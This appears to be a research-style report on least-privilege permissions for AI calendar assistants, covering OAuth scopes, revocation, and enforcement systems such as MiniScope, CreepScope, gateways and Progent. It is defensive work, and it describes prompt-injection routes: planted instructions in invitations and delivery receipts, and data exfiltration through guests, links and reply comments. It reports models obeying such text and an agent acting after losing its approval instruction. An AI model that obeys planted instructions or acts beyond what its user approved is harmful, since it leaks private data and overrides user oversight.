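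A company can limit the damage by allowing only free/busy sharing with outsiders. Outsiders then see only busy times, even when a sharing rule gives the public "writer" access. Personal accounts have no administrator to set such a limit.

An app with only the calendar.events scope can still change the visibility of individual events. On a shared calendar, only the guests can see the details of a private event. If an app changes the event to "public", everyone with reader access can see them. Every colleague with that access could then read the details of a medical appointment that the user had marked as private. The change has no effect on a calendar the user doesn't share.

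Since July 2026, Google has ignored attempts to make a single occurrence of a recurring event less private, so an app has to change the whole series. This prevents some accidents, but an assistant that responds by changing the series could make things worse. With a weekly therapy appointment, for example, it would expose every session instead of one.

Assistants can also expose a meeting by reusing its video link. In February 2026, Google warned developers that using the same Google Meet code for different events can reveal meeting details to the wrong people. An assistant could easily make this mistake by copying this week's meeting to create next week's.

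### Does a calendar connector complete the "lethal trifecta"?

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) argues that an attacker can steal data from an assistant that has access to private data, is exposed to text an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. The attacker uses prompt injection to get the assistant to fetch the private data and send it out.

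Willison worried mainly about people who combine tools from different sources, but also gave an example in which a single connector could export private data. GitHub's MCP server could read private code and public issues, which anyone can write. It could also create pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, and include the private material in them.

A calendar connector can meet all three conditions too, depending on whether it can write:

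| Condition | Read-only connector | Read-write connector |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Yes | Yes |
| Text from outsiders | Yes, in invitations | Yes, in invitations |
| A way to send data out | Not through the calendar | Yes, through guests and shared events |

Users can reduce their exposure to text from outsiders by setting Google Calendar to automatically add invitations only from known senders. But Google counts the user's contacts, people they have interacted with, and everyone in the same organization as known, so it would still add invitations from an attacker who had taken over a colleague's account.

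A read-only connector is safer, but the host application may still let the assistant send data out. Willison points out that a tool can leak data by loading an image or offering the user a link, since the web address can contain the stolen text. An assistant with a read-only calendar connector and a web browser therefore meets all three conditions for data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out.

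An assistant that can only accept or decline invitations might still send private details out of the account. Google Calendar's ordinary interface lets guests add a comment when they reply to an invitation. If the assistant's connector also let it fill in that field, it could include those details in its reply to the organizer.

Data theft is possible when an assistant meets the three conditions, but that doesn't establish how likely it is. Willison wrote in June 2025 that an attacker could "easily" trick such an assistant, which is probably too strong for the best models now. Willison also acknowledges that vendors promptly fixed almost all the reported cases, usually by blocking the route the data took out of the account. Miggo's report seven months later involved a different route, which suggests that blocking routes one at a time leaves others open.

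Willison advises users to avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out. This is hard with a calendar, because people want assistants to read invitations and send them. But few requests need all three. An assistant could create a dentist appointment with no guests, for example, without being able to invite anyone. An assistant with only free/busy access would see neither the private details nor any planted text.

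### What revoking access undoes

When a user revokes a grant, Google refuses the app's later requests. Data that has already left stays where it is:

| What the assistant did | What remains after revocation | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Read events | The vendor's copies | Delete the chats or the account, depending on the vendor |
| Invited a guest | The guest's copy and any email | Remove the guest or delete the event |
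| Added a sharing rule | The rule | Remove the rule in the calendar's settings |

Deleting an event can't remove an email that Google has already sent or a copy a guest has made. Removing a sharing rule stops further viewing but can't take back what people have already seen.

Users can easily overlook the vendor's copies because they never see them. In August 2026, Claire Vo, the founder of an AI product, disconnected the personal assistant Instinct from a Google account. Three hours later, Instinct summarized Vo's emails. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026), Vo said that the connector was off but that Instinct had kept copies of the emails to search later. The last email it had stored was from before the disconnection.

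AI Incident Database found no confirmation that Instinct continued to access Vo's Gmail account after revocation, and the date of the last stored email suggests that revocation worked as intended. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data*, however, states that Instinct continued to access inboxes after users had revoked access, which would mean that Google's revocation had failed.

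Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), revised five days after the incident, treats revoking access and deleting data as separate steps. Users can revoke access by telling the assistant or changing a setting. They can request deletion of the data Instinct collected from Google, or delete it themselves by deleting their Instinct account.

The policy covers calendar details as well as email, so a user who disconnected in August might still get answers about July's meetings. According to the policy, linking Google Workspace also gives Instinct access to Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides and Tasks along with the calendar. Someone who only wanted help with scheduling could therefore leave behind copies of emails and files as well as appointments.

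Searching a stored copy is faster than fetching years of messages for every question, and a user who disconnects by accident may not want to start again. But a user who disconnects on purpose probably expects the vendor to delete the data. Instinct could offer that option when the user disconnects. Until the vendor deletes its copies, someone who breaks into its servers can read the user's old appointments without a Google token.

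## What a narrower permission would look like

A permission can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. Google's calendar.readonly scope allows no changes, but it covers every event from every year. The calendar.app.created scope leaves the user's own calendars alone, but an app can use it to delete everything on the calendars it created. At least six limits can vary separately:

| Dimension | What it limits | What the dentist request needs |
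|---|---|---|
| Action | What the assistant can do | Check busy times and create an event |
| Events | Which events it can act on | Only the event it creates |
| Dates | Which part of the calendar it can reach | The afternoon of Thursday, December 10 |
| Fields | Which details it can see or write | The start and end of busy periods; the title and time of the new event |
| Recipients | Who can receive information from it | Nobody except the user |
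| Duration | How long the permission lasts | An hour, or until the event exists |

Surapani and colleagues describe a tool call in a similar way, by its operation, target, arguments and timing, among other things.

The smallest permission needed for the dentist request would let the assistant see when the user is busy between noon and 6 p.m. on Thursday, December 10, and add one private event with no guests to the user's main calendar during that time. The permission would expire after an hour. The event is private because colleagues who can view the calendar might otherwise read the word "Dentist".

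With this permission, the assistant couldn't delete or rewrite anything, and it could export at most one afternoon's busy times. It would never read the text of an invitation, so an attacker couldn't use one to give it instructions. It could still pick the wrong hour. If the afternoon were full, it couldn't move a clashing meeting or tell the user what was in the way.

### Writing the permission as a structured request

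A scope is a fixed name, so a provider would need a separate scope for every combination of dates, guests and expiry times. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), a proposed internet standard by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, instead adds a field called authorization_details, in which an app describes the access it wants as structured data. The standard's main example is permission to pay 123.50 euros to one named merchant.

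If the user asked for the dentist appointment at 10 a.m. on December 5 in New York, the request could look like this:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "calendar",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "datatypes": ["busy_times"],
    "identifier": "primary",
    "from": "2026-12-10T12:00:00-05:00",
    "to": "2026-12-10T18:00:00-05:00",
    "expires": "2026-12-05T11:00:00-05:00"
  },
  {
    "type": "calendar",
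    "actions": ["create"],
    "datatypes": ["events"],
    "identifier": "primary",
    "from": "2026-12-10T12:00:00-05:00",
    "to": "2026-12-10T18:00:00-05:00",
    "max_events": 1,
    "guests": "none",
    "visibility": "private",
    "expires": "2026-12-05T11:00:00-05:00"
  }
]
```

The fields type, actions, datatypes and identifier come from the standard. The "calendar" type and the other fields are made up for this example. The standard leaves such details to each provider, which must reject any type or field it doesn't recognize. Before an assistant could send this request to Google, Google would have to define a calendar type, design a consent screen for it and make its calendar service check every limit.

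The request has two parts because the standard applies every action listed in a part to every data type listed in that part. If a single part listed "read" and "create" as actions and "busy_times" and "events" as data types, the request would also cover reading events.

The user can also fill in some details of a permission when consenting to it. For example, an app can request access to bank accounts and let the user choose which ones. Similarly, a calendar app could leave the date blank and let the user choose December 10 or 17, which would settle what "next Thursday" meant.

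Structured requests are harder to compare than scopes. Lodderstedt and colleagues define no general method for deciding whether a new request exceeds what the user has already approved, because that depends on what each provider's fields mean. Developers also need to find out which fields a provider accepts. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), which is still a draft, proposes that providers publish this information in a machine-readable form and return a standard error when a request is too narrow.

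### A better set of calendar permissions

If every task needed its own request, users would see a consent screen every time. Most would probably want some permissions that last. Four additions to today's scopes would cover much of what people ask calendar assistants to do:

- **Create only:** add events, but never change or delete one.
- **Own events:** add events, and change or delete only those the assistant added.
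- **Upcoming events:** add, change or delete events that haven't started yet.
- **No outside guests:** add, change or delete events whose guests all belong to the user's organization.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes for measuring what an AI agent has the power to bring about, and seven of them involve calendars. The table below applies the four permissions to six of these seven, and to cleaning up duplicate events. The seventh, reading an event's private description, would need a separate reading permission.

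| Task | Create only | Own events | Upcoming events | No outside guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create an event | Yes | Yes | If it is in the future | If all guests are colleagues |
| Move an event | No | If the assistant added it | If it hasn't started | If all guests are colleagues |
| Cancel an event | No | If the assistant added it | If it hasn't started | If all guests are colleagues |
| Cancel one meeting in a series | No | If the assistant added the series | If that meeting hasn't started | If all guests are colleagues |
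| Add a guest to an event | No | If the assistant added it | If it hasn't started | Colleagues only |
| Accept an invitation | No | No | If the event hasn't started | If everyone invited is a colleague |
| Remove duplicates | No | Only copies the assistant added | Only upcoming copies | Only if all guests are colleagues |

#### Rescheduling and duplicates

Create-only access is the safest of the four for existing records, but it makes rescheduling impossible. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that failed a rescheduling task in a simulated environment because it created a new event and left the original in place. The agent then wrote itself a rule to edit the original or, if it couldn't, to create a new event and delete the original. With create-only access, it could neither edit nor delete the original, so every rescheduled meeting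 would appear twice.

Cleaning up duplicates is harder still. Suppose a user imported an old calendar twice and now has two copies of 300 events, 250 of them in the past. An assistant with the own-events permission couldn't remove any of the extra copies, because it didn't add them. With the upcoming-events permission, it could remove only the 50 extra copies of upcoming events. An assistant with create-only access might even add a duplicate by retrying after an error, and it couldn't remove the second copy.

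Many requests also mix several kinds of access. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a set of test tasks for agents, includes a task in which a user schedules a game session and then wants more information added to its description. The own-events permission is enough for that. In another task, the user wants the agent to create a new calendar and to find and delete an event called "Grandfather Paradox Demonstration". The own-events permission would probably block the deletion, since the agent has to search for an existing event.

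#### Details that matter

To limit an assistant to events it created, the provider has to record which app added each event. It also needs a rule for events that the user edits later. If the user adds notes to an appointment that the assistant created, deleting the appointment would also delete those notes. The provider could end the assistant's control over an event as soon as anyone else edits it.

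For the upcoming-events permission, the provider should check both the old and the new time of an event. Otherwise an assistant could move next week's meeting into last year and be unable to move it back. The provider would also have to block changes to a whole recurring series once any of its meetings have taken place, and require the app to split the series instead. The consultant who bills by the hour would need a grace period of a day or so, so that the assistant could record when a meeting actually ended.

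The rule against outside guests blocks the common task of moving a meeting with a client. A looser version could let the assistant change the time of such a meeting but not its text or guest list. The client would then learn the new time and little else. Personal accounts have no organization to define who counts as outside, so the provider might use the user's contacts instead.

The provider also has to limit results rather than particular requests. Chen and colleagues found that the planning mode of OpenCode, a coding agent, restricted its normal file-editing tool but still let the agent run commands. In both planning and ordinary mode, the agent could bring about the same 537 of the 599 outcomes. A calendar permission that blocked deletion but allowed unlimited editing would have the same flaw, since an edit can do as much damage as a deletion.

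The best lasting permission for an ordinary user would probably let the assistant add events, change the times of upcoming ones without touching their text, and delete only events it had added. This would be enough to book a dentist appointment or move a clashing meeting, although the assistant would also have to see the titles of upcoming events to identify the right one. For a job like removing 300 duplicates, the user could grant wider access for an hour.

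### Computing the smallest set of scopes

Until providers offer better permissions, an assistant can at least avoid requesting more of the existing scopes than it needs. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, built a program that does this automatically. It sits between the agent and the user's accounts and works as follows:

1. MiniScope reads the provider's documentation to learn which scopes authorize each kind of request.
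2. The agent submits a plan that lists the requests it intends to make.
3. MiniScope finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the whole plan.
4. If the set includes scopes the user hasn't approved, MiniScope asks. The user can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse.
5. MiniScope checks each call and blocks any that the approved scopes don't cover. It attaches the user's real credentials itself, so the agent never sees them.

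The third step is an integer program, a type of optimization problem in which each choice is all or nothing. The variable x(*s*) is 1 if MiniScope selects scope *s* and 0 if it doesn't. MiniScope minimizes the sum of cost(*s*) × x(*s*), where cost(*s*) is the number of kinds of request that *s* authorizes. The selected scopes must together cover every request in the plan.

Suppose the full calendar scope has a weight of 37, calendar.events a weight of 12 and calendar.events.freebusy a weight of 1. A plan to check busy times and create an event could use either the full scope or the other two together. MiniScope would choose the pair because its total weight is 13, which is lower than 37.

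A simpler program could pick the narrowest scope for each request separately, but this doesn't always give the best overall set. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 kinds of request are available through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy, and one mid-level scope may cover several requests with less total access than a collection of narrower ones.

#### How well it works

The researchers tested MiniScope on the permissions of ten real services, including Google Calendar and Outlook Calendar, with requests that a language model wrote. For comparison, they asked five models to choose the scopes themselves. The proprietary models made the minimal choice 70–83% of the time, and the open-source models 20–34%. MiniScope's own answers define the minimal choice, so the comparison doesn't show that those answers are the safest. The models are at least a year old.

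The researchers then applied the method to the connectors of ChatGPT and Claude and found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Google Calendar connector was advertised as read-only at the time, but its scopes authorized 12 kinds of request, including changing and deleting events. Scopes that authorized five would have been enough. Claude's calendar connector requested no extra access. Both products can now change events, so these figures are out of date.

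MiniScope made tasks only 1–6% slower, not counting the time users took to respond. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, simulated users had to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. A simulated user who judged each request individually had to give about a quarter as many confirmations as under a system that asked separately about every kind of request.

#### What it can't do

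MiniScope can't create a permission the provider doesn't offer. For the dentist request, it would still have to use a scope that allows deletion. If the user approved calendar.events and the agent then followed a planted instruction to delete a meeting, MiniScope would allow the call. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Counting kinds of request can also give a misleading answer. calendar.events.owned authorizes more kinds of request than calendar.events, so it counts as broader, even though it reaches fewer calendars. If either scope would do, MiniScope would choose calendar.events, and a secretary's assistant could then change events on any director's calendar that the secretary can edit.

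### Starting small and asking for more

An assistant doesn't have to know its whole plan in advance. Model Context Protocol recommends that clients begin with few scopes and request others as operations need them. Suppose an assistant has only free/busy access and the user asks it to move a meeting:

1. The assistant tries to change the event with its existing token.
2. The server refuses with an "insufficient_scope" error, which names the scopes the operation needs.
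3. The client asks for those scopes, along with all the ones it requested before.
4. If the user agrees, the client receives a new token and tries again.

The initial permission should be read-only and expose little data. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, as quoted in WunderGraph's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, recommends starting with "only low-risk discovery/read operations". For a calendar, free/busy access fits that description much better than calendar.readonly, which also exposes the details of every event.

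WunderGraph, a software company, hit an infinite loop when its server listed only the scopes for the current operation and the client didn't add them to the ones it already had. A calendar client with this fault might gain permission to edit but lose permission to read, then request permission to read again and lose permission to edit. Combining old and new scopes prevents the loop but also lets permissions accumulate.

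#### Permissions that outlast their use

*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this accumulation. At each step of a task, it counts the permissions an agent holds but doesn't need for that step, then adds up the counts.

A user might ask an assistant to read Thursday's events, move a meeting and add a dentist appointment, with each step needing a different permission. If the assistant holds all three permissions throughout, it has two unneeded permissions at each step, or six in total. If it gets each permission when first needed and keeps it, it has zero, one and then two unneeded permissions, or three in total. If each permission instead expires after its step, the total is zero.

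The researchers applied this measure to 12 tasks of four to seven steps, involving storage, messages and cloud services:

| How the agent receives permissions | Average total of unneeded permissions | Part due to permissions the agent had finished using |
|---|---|---|
| Everything available, from the start | 117.33 | 13 |
| Everything the task needs, from the start | 26 | 13 |
| Each when first needed, then kept | 13 | 13 |
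| Each for one step only | 0 | 0 |

Asking for permissions as the need arises halved the total compared with granting everything the task needed at the start. The agent still kept permissions it had finished using, because only expiry or revocation removes those.

In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2 7B, handled a simulated email task. After it sent the message the user wanted, it received a delivery receipt containing planted instructions to send another to an outsider. The model tried to send the second message every time. The message went out in all nine runs where the model still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired.

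This is a best case for expiring permissions because the researchers wrote the tasks themselves and told the system exactly which permission each step needed, which no real calendar provider would know. The email test used only one task and one old model. Still, expiring permissions would clearly be useful for one-off calendar tasks, such as moving a single meeting.

### When no permission is the smallest

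MiniScope and similar systems rely on determining which of two permissions is smaller. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) shows that this isn't always possible.

Xu compares permissions by the operations they allow. Permission A is no larger than permission B if B allows every operation that A allows. A permission is sufficient for a task if it allows every operation in the task. A sufficient permission is minimal if no other sufficient permission allows only some of the operations it allows.

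Suppose the dentist request needs two operations, checking busy times and creating an event, and a provider offers only these two permissions:

| Operation | Permission A | Permission B |
|---|---|---|
| Check busy times | Yes | Yes |
| Create an event | Yes | Yes |
| Delete events | Yes | No |
| Read event details | No | Yes |

Either permission A or permission B is sufficient for the task, and neither includes the other. A endangers the user's records, and B their privacy. The provider could solve this by adding a permission that covers only the two operations the task needs.

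In BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, an app that needs to read a project's basic details can use either the bigquery scope or the cloud-platform.read-only scope. The bigquery scope allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something. The cloud-platform.read-only scope allows 565 operations, 61 of which Xu counts as changes. The bigquery scope therefore allows fewer operations overall but more that change something.

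#### How often this happens

Xu looked for such cases in the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish:

| Tasks | Number of tasks | Share with no single smallest permission |
|---|---|---|
| Google: all operations on one type of resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Microsoft Graph: app acting for a work user | 493 | 29.8% |
| Microsoft Graph: app acting on its own | 450 | 30.7% |
| Microsoft Graph: app acting for a personal user | 24 | 33.3% |

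Xu attributes Google's lower rate to its finer scopes. The tasks come from the structure of the tables, not from what people ask assistants to do, so the percentages don't measure how often a calendar assistant would face this problem.

They probably understate the problem for the permissions proposed here. Xu's comparison leaves out dates, recipients and which calendars a permission covers, and Xu notes that finer distinctions can only make more permissions incomparable. For example, an assistant could move next week's staff meeting with either the upcoming-events permission or the no-outside-guests permission. A consultant who bills from old entries might prefer the limit on dates, and a lawyer with confidential notes might prefer the limit on guests.

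A program that always returns one answer hides this choice. MiniScope makes it by counting kinds of request. Microsoft gives each permission a level from 1 to 4, but two permissions that are each enough for the same task can both be level 4, although one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses to which an app can send requests) and the other reaches 11.

Leaving the choice to a language model isn't a complete solution either. Xu gave six leading models a mixture of minimal and larger permissions and asked for the one that granted the least extra authority. They chose a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was better than the chosen one on at least one of Xu's four risk measures and no worse on the others. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request.

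In the same study, a program was tested on 23,448 artificial tasks using Google's services. By choosing the narrowest permission available at each step, it ended up with the smallest set of permissions for the whole task at least 98.8% of the time. With Google's scopes, an assistant therefore gains little by planning its permissions ahead.

### Would narrower permissions be practical?

#### Too many choices

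Even three settings for each of the six dimensions would give 729 possible permissions, too many for anyone to choose from sensibly. Zhu and colleagues kept MiniScope fairly coarse because they feared that users would approve detailed requests without reading them.

But users don't need to see the whole catalogue. The plain-language version of the dentist permission covers all six dimensions in three sentences. A provider could offer a few ready-made permissions for common uses and keep structured requests for unusual ones. Users may also be more willing to accept narrower requests, as the OAuthHub survey suggested.

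The way a permission is described matters too. When Xu showed the six models only the names of several minimal permissions, they chose the one with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time. This rose to 79.9% when Xu added the number of operations each permission allowed. People may respond differently, but names alone are probably a poor guide for them too.

#### Tasks that change midway

If a meeting conflicts with the dentist appointment, the assistant may need permission to move the meeting. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose giving an agent a small set of permissions and letting it borrow others for a limited time, within a boundary its owner has set. Borrowing draws on a budget that refills. A calendar assistant might normally have free/busy access and borrow, for ten minutes, permission to move one upcoming meeting.

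More powerful permissions have higher weights, which might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The system multiplies these weights as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. The multiplier is 1 / (1 − p), where p is the share of the combination that the agent has already held in that session. It is 1.5 after one of the three and 3 after two, and the system always refuses the third.

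This suits a task that grows from adding an event to moving one. It would be awkward for a user who wants the assistant to read Thursday's events and then invite a client, because reading the events already accounts for two of the three. The researchers propose their system but haven't tested how well it works.

#### Wrongful refusals

A narrow permission will sometimes block something the user wants. The user usually notices this at once and can grant more access, whereas a change to an old record may go unnoticed for months. This is a good reason to be strict about deletion and changes to past events, and more relaxed about moving next week's meetings.

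A refusal does more harm when it comes halfway through a task. If an assistant is splitting a recurring series and has permission to end the old series but not to create the new one, the future meetings disappear. The host should therefore check that the assistant has permission for both changes before it makes either.

Frequent refusals could also push users to grant full access, which would leave them less protected than a moderately broad permission. None of these studies measured how often narrow permissions would block ordinary calendar requests, so it is unclear how often this would happen. In CreepScope's email test, the agent completed every required step even with expiring permissions, but the researchers had told the system in advance what each step would need.

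## Where limits can be enforced

A narrower permission protects a calendar only if some component refuses forbidden requests regardless of what the assistant decides. That component is called the enforcement point. Google's scope check is one example. If a token carries only the calendar.readonly scope, Google refuses to delete an event, whether the assistant made a mistake, followed planted instructions or did what the user asked.

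Summer Yue's instruction to wait for approval fails this test, because nothing else stopped the agent once it had lost the instruction. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) calls prompts a brittle guardrail because they rely on the same fallible model to interpret the task and enforce its own limits.

### Why tool annotations aren't limits

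MCP lets a server label its tools with annotations, and four of these describe risk:

| Annotation | Question it answers | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | Can its changes destroy something, rather than only add to it? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside people or systems? | Yes |

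The defaults are cautious, so a client should treat an unlabeled tool as one that might delete things. However, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), many servers omit the labels, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint and lets each client decide how much weight to give it.

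Even an accurate annotation describes the tool rather than the particular call, so delete_event is marked destructive whether it deletes a duplicate lunch next week or the only record of a 2019 medical appointment.

Annotations can still help with enforcement. A host can enforce a limit by refusing every tool that a trusted server has marked destructive. Relying on the annotations is reasonable for Google's own Calendar server, but much less so for a server the user found online.

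Security scanners don't enforce limits on calls either. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) describes a scanner that checks servers for risky abilities before anyone installs them. In a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the scanner flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers when it only read their code. It flagged all nine when it ran them in a sandbox. A company can use the results to reject a server, but the scanner won't stop a server the company has accepted from deleting data.

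### Four places to put a limit

A limit could sit with the calendar provider, in a gateway between the assistant and the provider, in the host or in the model. They differ mainly in what information they have and how easily a request can avoid them:

| | Provider | Gateway | Host | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the token? | Yes | Yes, if it makes the calls to the provider | Usually | Normally not |
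| Has the call's arguments? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, it writes them |
| Knows the event's history? | Yes | If it looks it up or keeps records | Only what the assistant has read | Only what it has read |
| Knows what the user asked? | No | Only if the host passes it on | Yes | Yes |
| What can it block? | Any request to the calendar | Calls sent through it | Calls made in that host | Nothing, though it can choose not to make a call |
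| How can a request get past it? | With a broader token or the user's own sign-in | By another route to the provider | Through another host, or code that uses the token | Through planted text, a lost instruction or a mistake |
| Who does the work? | Google or Microsoft | The user's company or a vendor | The AI company or app developer | The model's developer |

#### The provider

The provider is the strongest place to enforce a limit on deletion, because every request to delete an event goes through it. A request made with a stolen token or by a faulty connector can bypass the host, but it still has to go through Google. But users and their employers can't add a rule that Google doesn't offer.

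Since July 2026, Google Cloud customers have been able to allow or deny individual MCP tools by name in their access policies. It is unclear whether this extends to the Calendar server. If it does, an administrator could block delete_event completely, but a rule based only on the tool's name would apply to past and future events alike.

A provider that wants special rules for AI assistants also has to know which requests come from them. Google now requires developers to identify AI agents that use its Workspace MCP servers, which cover Calendar, Gmail, Drive and other services. When a user grants access through an OAuth client, the server rejects that client's requests unless the developer has selected "Use this client for an AI-powered agent" for it. A developer whose app also has ordinary features must register a separate client for the agent.

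Service accounts, the program identities that companies use for domain-wide delegation, are an exception. Google manages them in a different place, which has no agent setting, so the server doesn't reject them for lacking it. The programs with the widest reach therefore don't have to identify themselves as agents, although Google still requires confirmation for their sensitive actions.

The setting lets administrators treat agents differently from other apps, but it doesn't itself restrict what an agent can do. Administrators can set access levels for agents, require users to review certain actions, attribute changes to the agent that made them, apply rules against data leaks and check audit logs. Users can't approve an action that an administrator has blocked.

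Google's *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026) describes a control center that brings such settings together for larger organizations, though some of the settings were still marked "Coming soon" when it launched in May. In August, Google (2026) started rolling out attribution, approval for sensitive steps and data-loss prevention rules for agents built in its Workspace Studio.

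Google requires agent identification for calls to its MCP servers but not for calls to the ordinary Calendar API. Developers who want the narrower calendar.app.created scope have to use the ordinary API, so the requirement may miss the most careful developers. If Google extended it to the ordinary API, it could offer a rule such as "agents can't delete past events" without changing anything for people who use the calendar themselves.

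#### A gateway

A gateway receives the assistant's tool calls, checks them and passes on the ones it allows. It can also check what comes back. Millstone and colleagues, who work at the data company Redpanda, describe a gateway that handles each call as follows:

1. It identifies the agent from information the agent can't change.
2. It works out what the call would do and to which records.
3. It allows the call, refuses it or holds it for a decision by someone else.
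4. It narrows an allowed call if necessary, for example by reducing the number of records requested.
5. It removes forbidden records and details from the response before the model reads it.

A gateway could remove the titles and descriptions of calendar invitations from strangers and leave only their times, which no Google scope does. Instructions planted in that text would then never reach the model.

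The design also has two layers of rules. Whoever is responsible for the data sets the maximum access, and the person who builds an agent can only reduce it. For example, a company could forbid all its agents to delete past events. The team that builds a scheduling agent could also forbid it to invite outsiders, but couldn't allow it to delete past events.

The researchers tested a simplified version of the gateway with four models in 3,621 trials, using imitations of two workplace systems, Jira and ServiceNow. They counted a failure when protected data reached the agent or its answer, or when a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the gateway reduced failures from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share of tasks that agents completed also fell substantially, from 79.1% to 60.9%, but many of the tasks completed without the gateway involved a leak. On the study's main measure, the share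 of tasks completed both usefully and safely, the gateway brought a rise of 21.8 percentage points.

The evaluation didn't cover the production system's controls on changes, so the results are better evidence that a gateway can prevent leaks than that it can prevent wrongful deletions. The gateway also didn't prevent every leak. In one trial, the agent inferred something about the hidden records from the number of records returned.

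A gateway works only if every call goes through it. Hiding delete_event from the tool list isn't enough if the agent can still call it. A user who also connects the assistant directly to Google lets it bypass the gateway. The safest arrangement is for the gateway to hold the only token.

Someone also has to set it up. The *Google Workspace* guide from SecureAuth, a commercial vendor, requires a Google Cloud project, a place in Google's preview program and an administrator with full control of the company's Google account. This is manageable for a company with an IT department, but few people would do it for a personal calendar.

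#### The host

The host has access to the user's request and the list of connected tools, so it can enforce rules that a calendar provider can't. For instance, it could block the assistant from opening web pages after it has read an invitation from a stranger. Anthropic and OpenAI write their own hosts, but many companies build theirs with ready-made frameworks.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents in June 2026. All three control which tools an agent has, but by default none of them checks whether the agent is allowed to make a particular call with particular values and refuses the call if it isn't.

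In the audit's payment example, an agent asks to change the account that receives a merchant's money and gives the attacker's account number. LangChain's normal process runs the call because the number has the right format. A calendar host built the same way would accept any well-formed event ID for deletion without checking whether the assistant is allowed to delete that event.

Developers can add the missing check themselves, and they can set up human approval in these frameworks. The audit therefore found weak defaults, not a flaw in every product built with the frameworks. It did not examine Claude, ChatGPT or the checks that Stripe's own servers perform.

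Mellafe Zuvic built a control called ScopeGate that refuses any call its rules don't explicitly allow. The rules must come from a source the model can't influence. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that received the reasons for earlier refusals. In a separate test, it allowed all 10 legitimate calls. These were small tests by the control's own developer, but they exposed a mistake in an early version, which accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number" because comparing that value with the spending limit didn't trigger a refusal.

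#### The model

A model can decline to delete an event, but it can't enforce a limit on itself, because whatever misleads the model also affects how it applies the limit. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which planted text presented an unauthorized action as part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted it.

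Cheaper models matter because a company that handles millions of scheduling requests has good reason to use them. An enforced limit blocks the same calls whichever model sends them.

### Progent: a new set of rules for each task

An administrator can't write separate rules for every request a user might make. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the rules and ordinary software enforces them. A developer can put Progent inside the host, or a user can run it as a gateway.

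Each rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. Rules that forbid a call come first, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. For the dentist request, it might work like this:

1. A language model reads the user's request and writes the first policy. It allows list_events for the afternoon of December 10, and create_event for the same period with no guests.
2. The assistant finds that only 3 p.m. is free. The language model proposes a new policy that allows an event only at 3 p.m., and Progent applies it automatically.
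3. An invitation on the calendar contains planted instructions. They persuade the language model to propose a policy that also allows delete_event.
4. Progent detects that this policy would expand the assistant's powers and asks for approval before applying it.

Progent distinguishes the two kinds of update with an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether one set of logical conditions implies another. A new policy takes effect automatically only if the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. An update that would expand the assistant's permissions therefore doesn't take effect automatically, even if the language model has been fooled into proposing it.

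#### How well it works

The researchers tested Progent mainly with GPT-4o, on two collections of tasks with planted instructions. In AgentDojo, which includes calendar tasks, the success rate of attacks depended on how Progent handled the policy:

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defense | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion accepted | 1.0% |
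| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

In the other collection, ASB, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Stronger models also benefited. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 6.8% to 0.5%.

The 1.0% figure comes from runs that accepted every expansion, as a careless user might, so the solver's check did not contribute to it. Most of the improvement came from the first policy, which the language model wrote before reading anything an attacker could have planted.

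*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that planted text could cause Progent's updates to loosen its limits. The current version of Progent uses the solver to address this, but the protection depends on a reviewer rejecting bad expansions. Only 6% of updates in AgentDojo needed review, so the reviewer wouldn't face constant requests.

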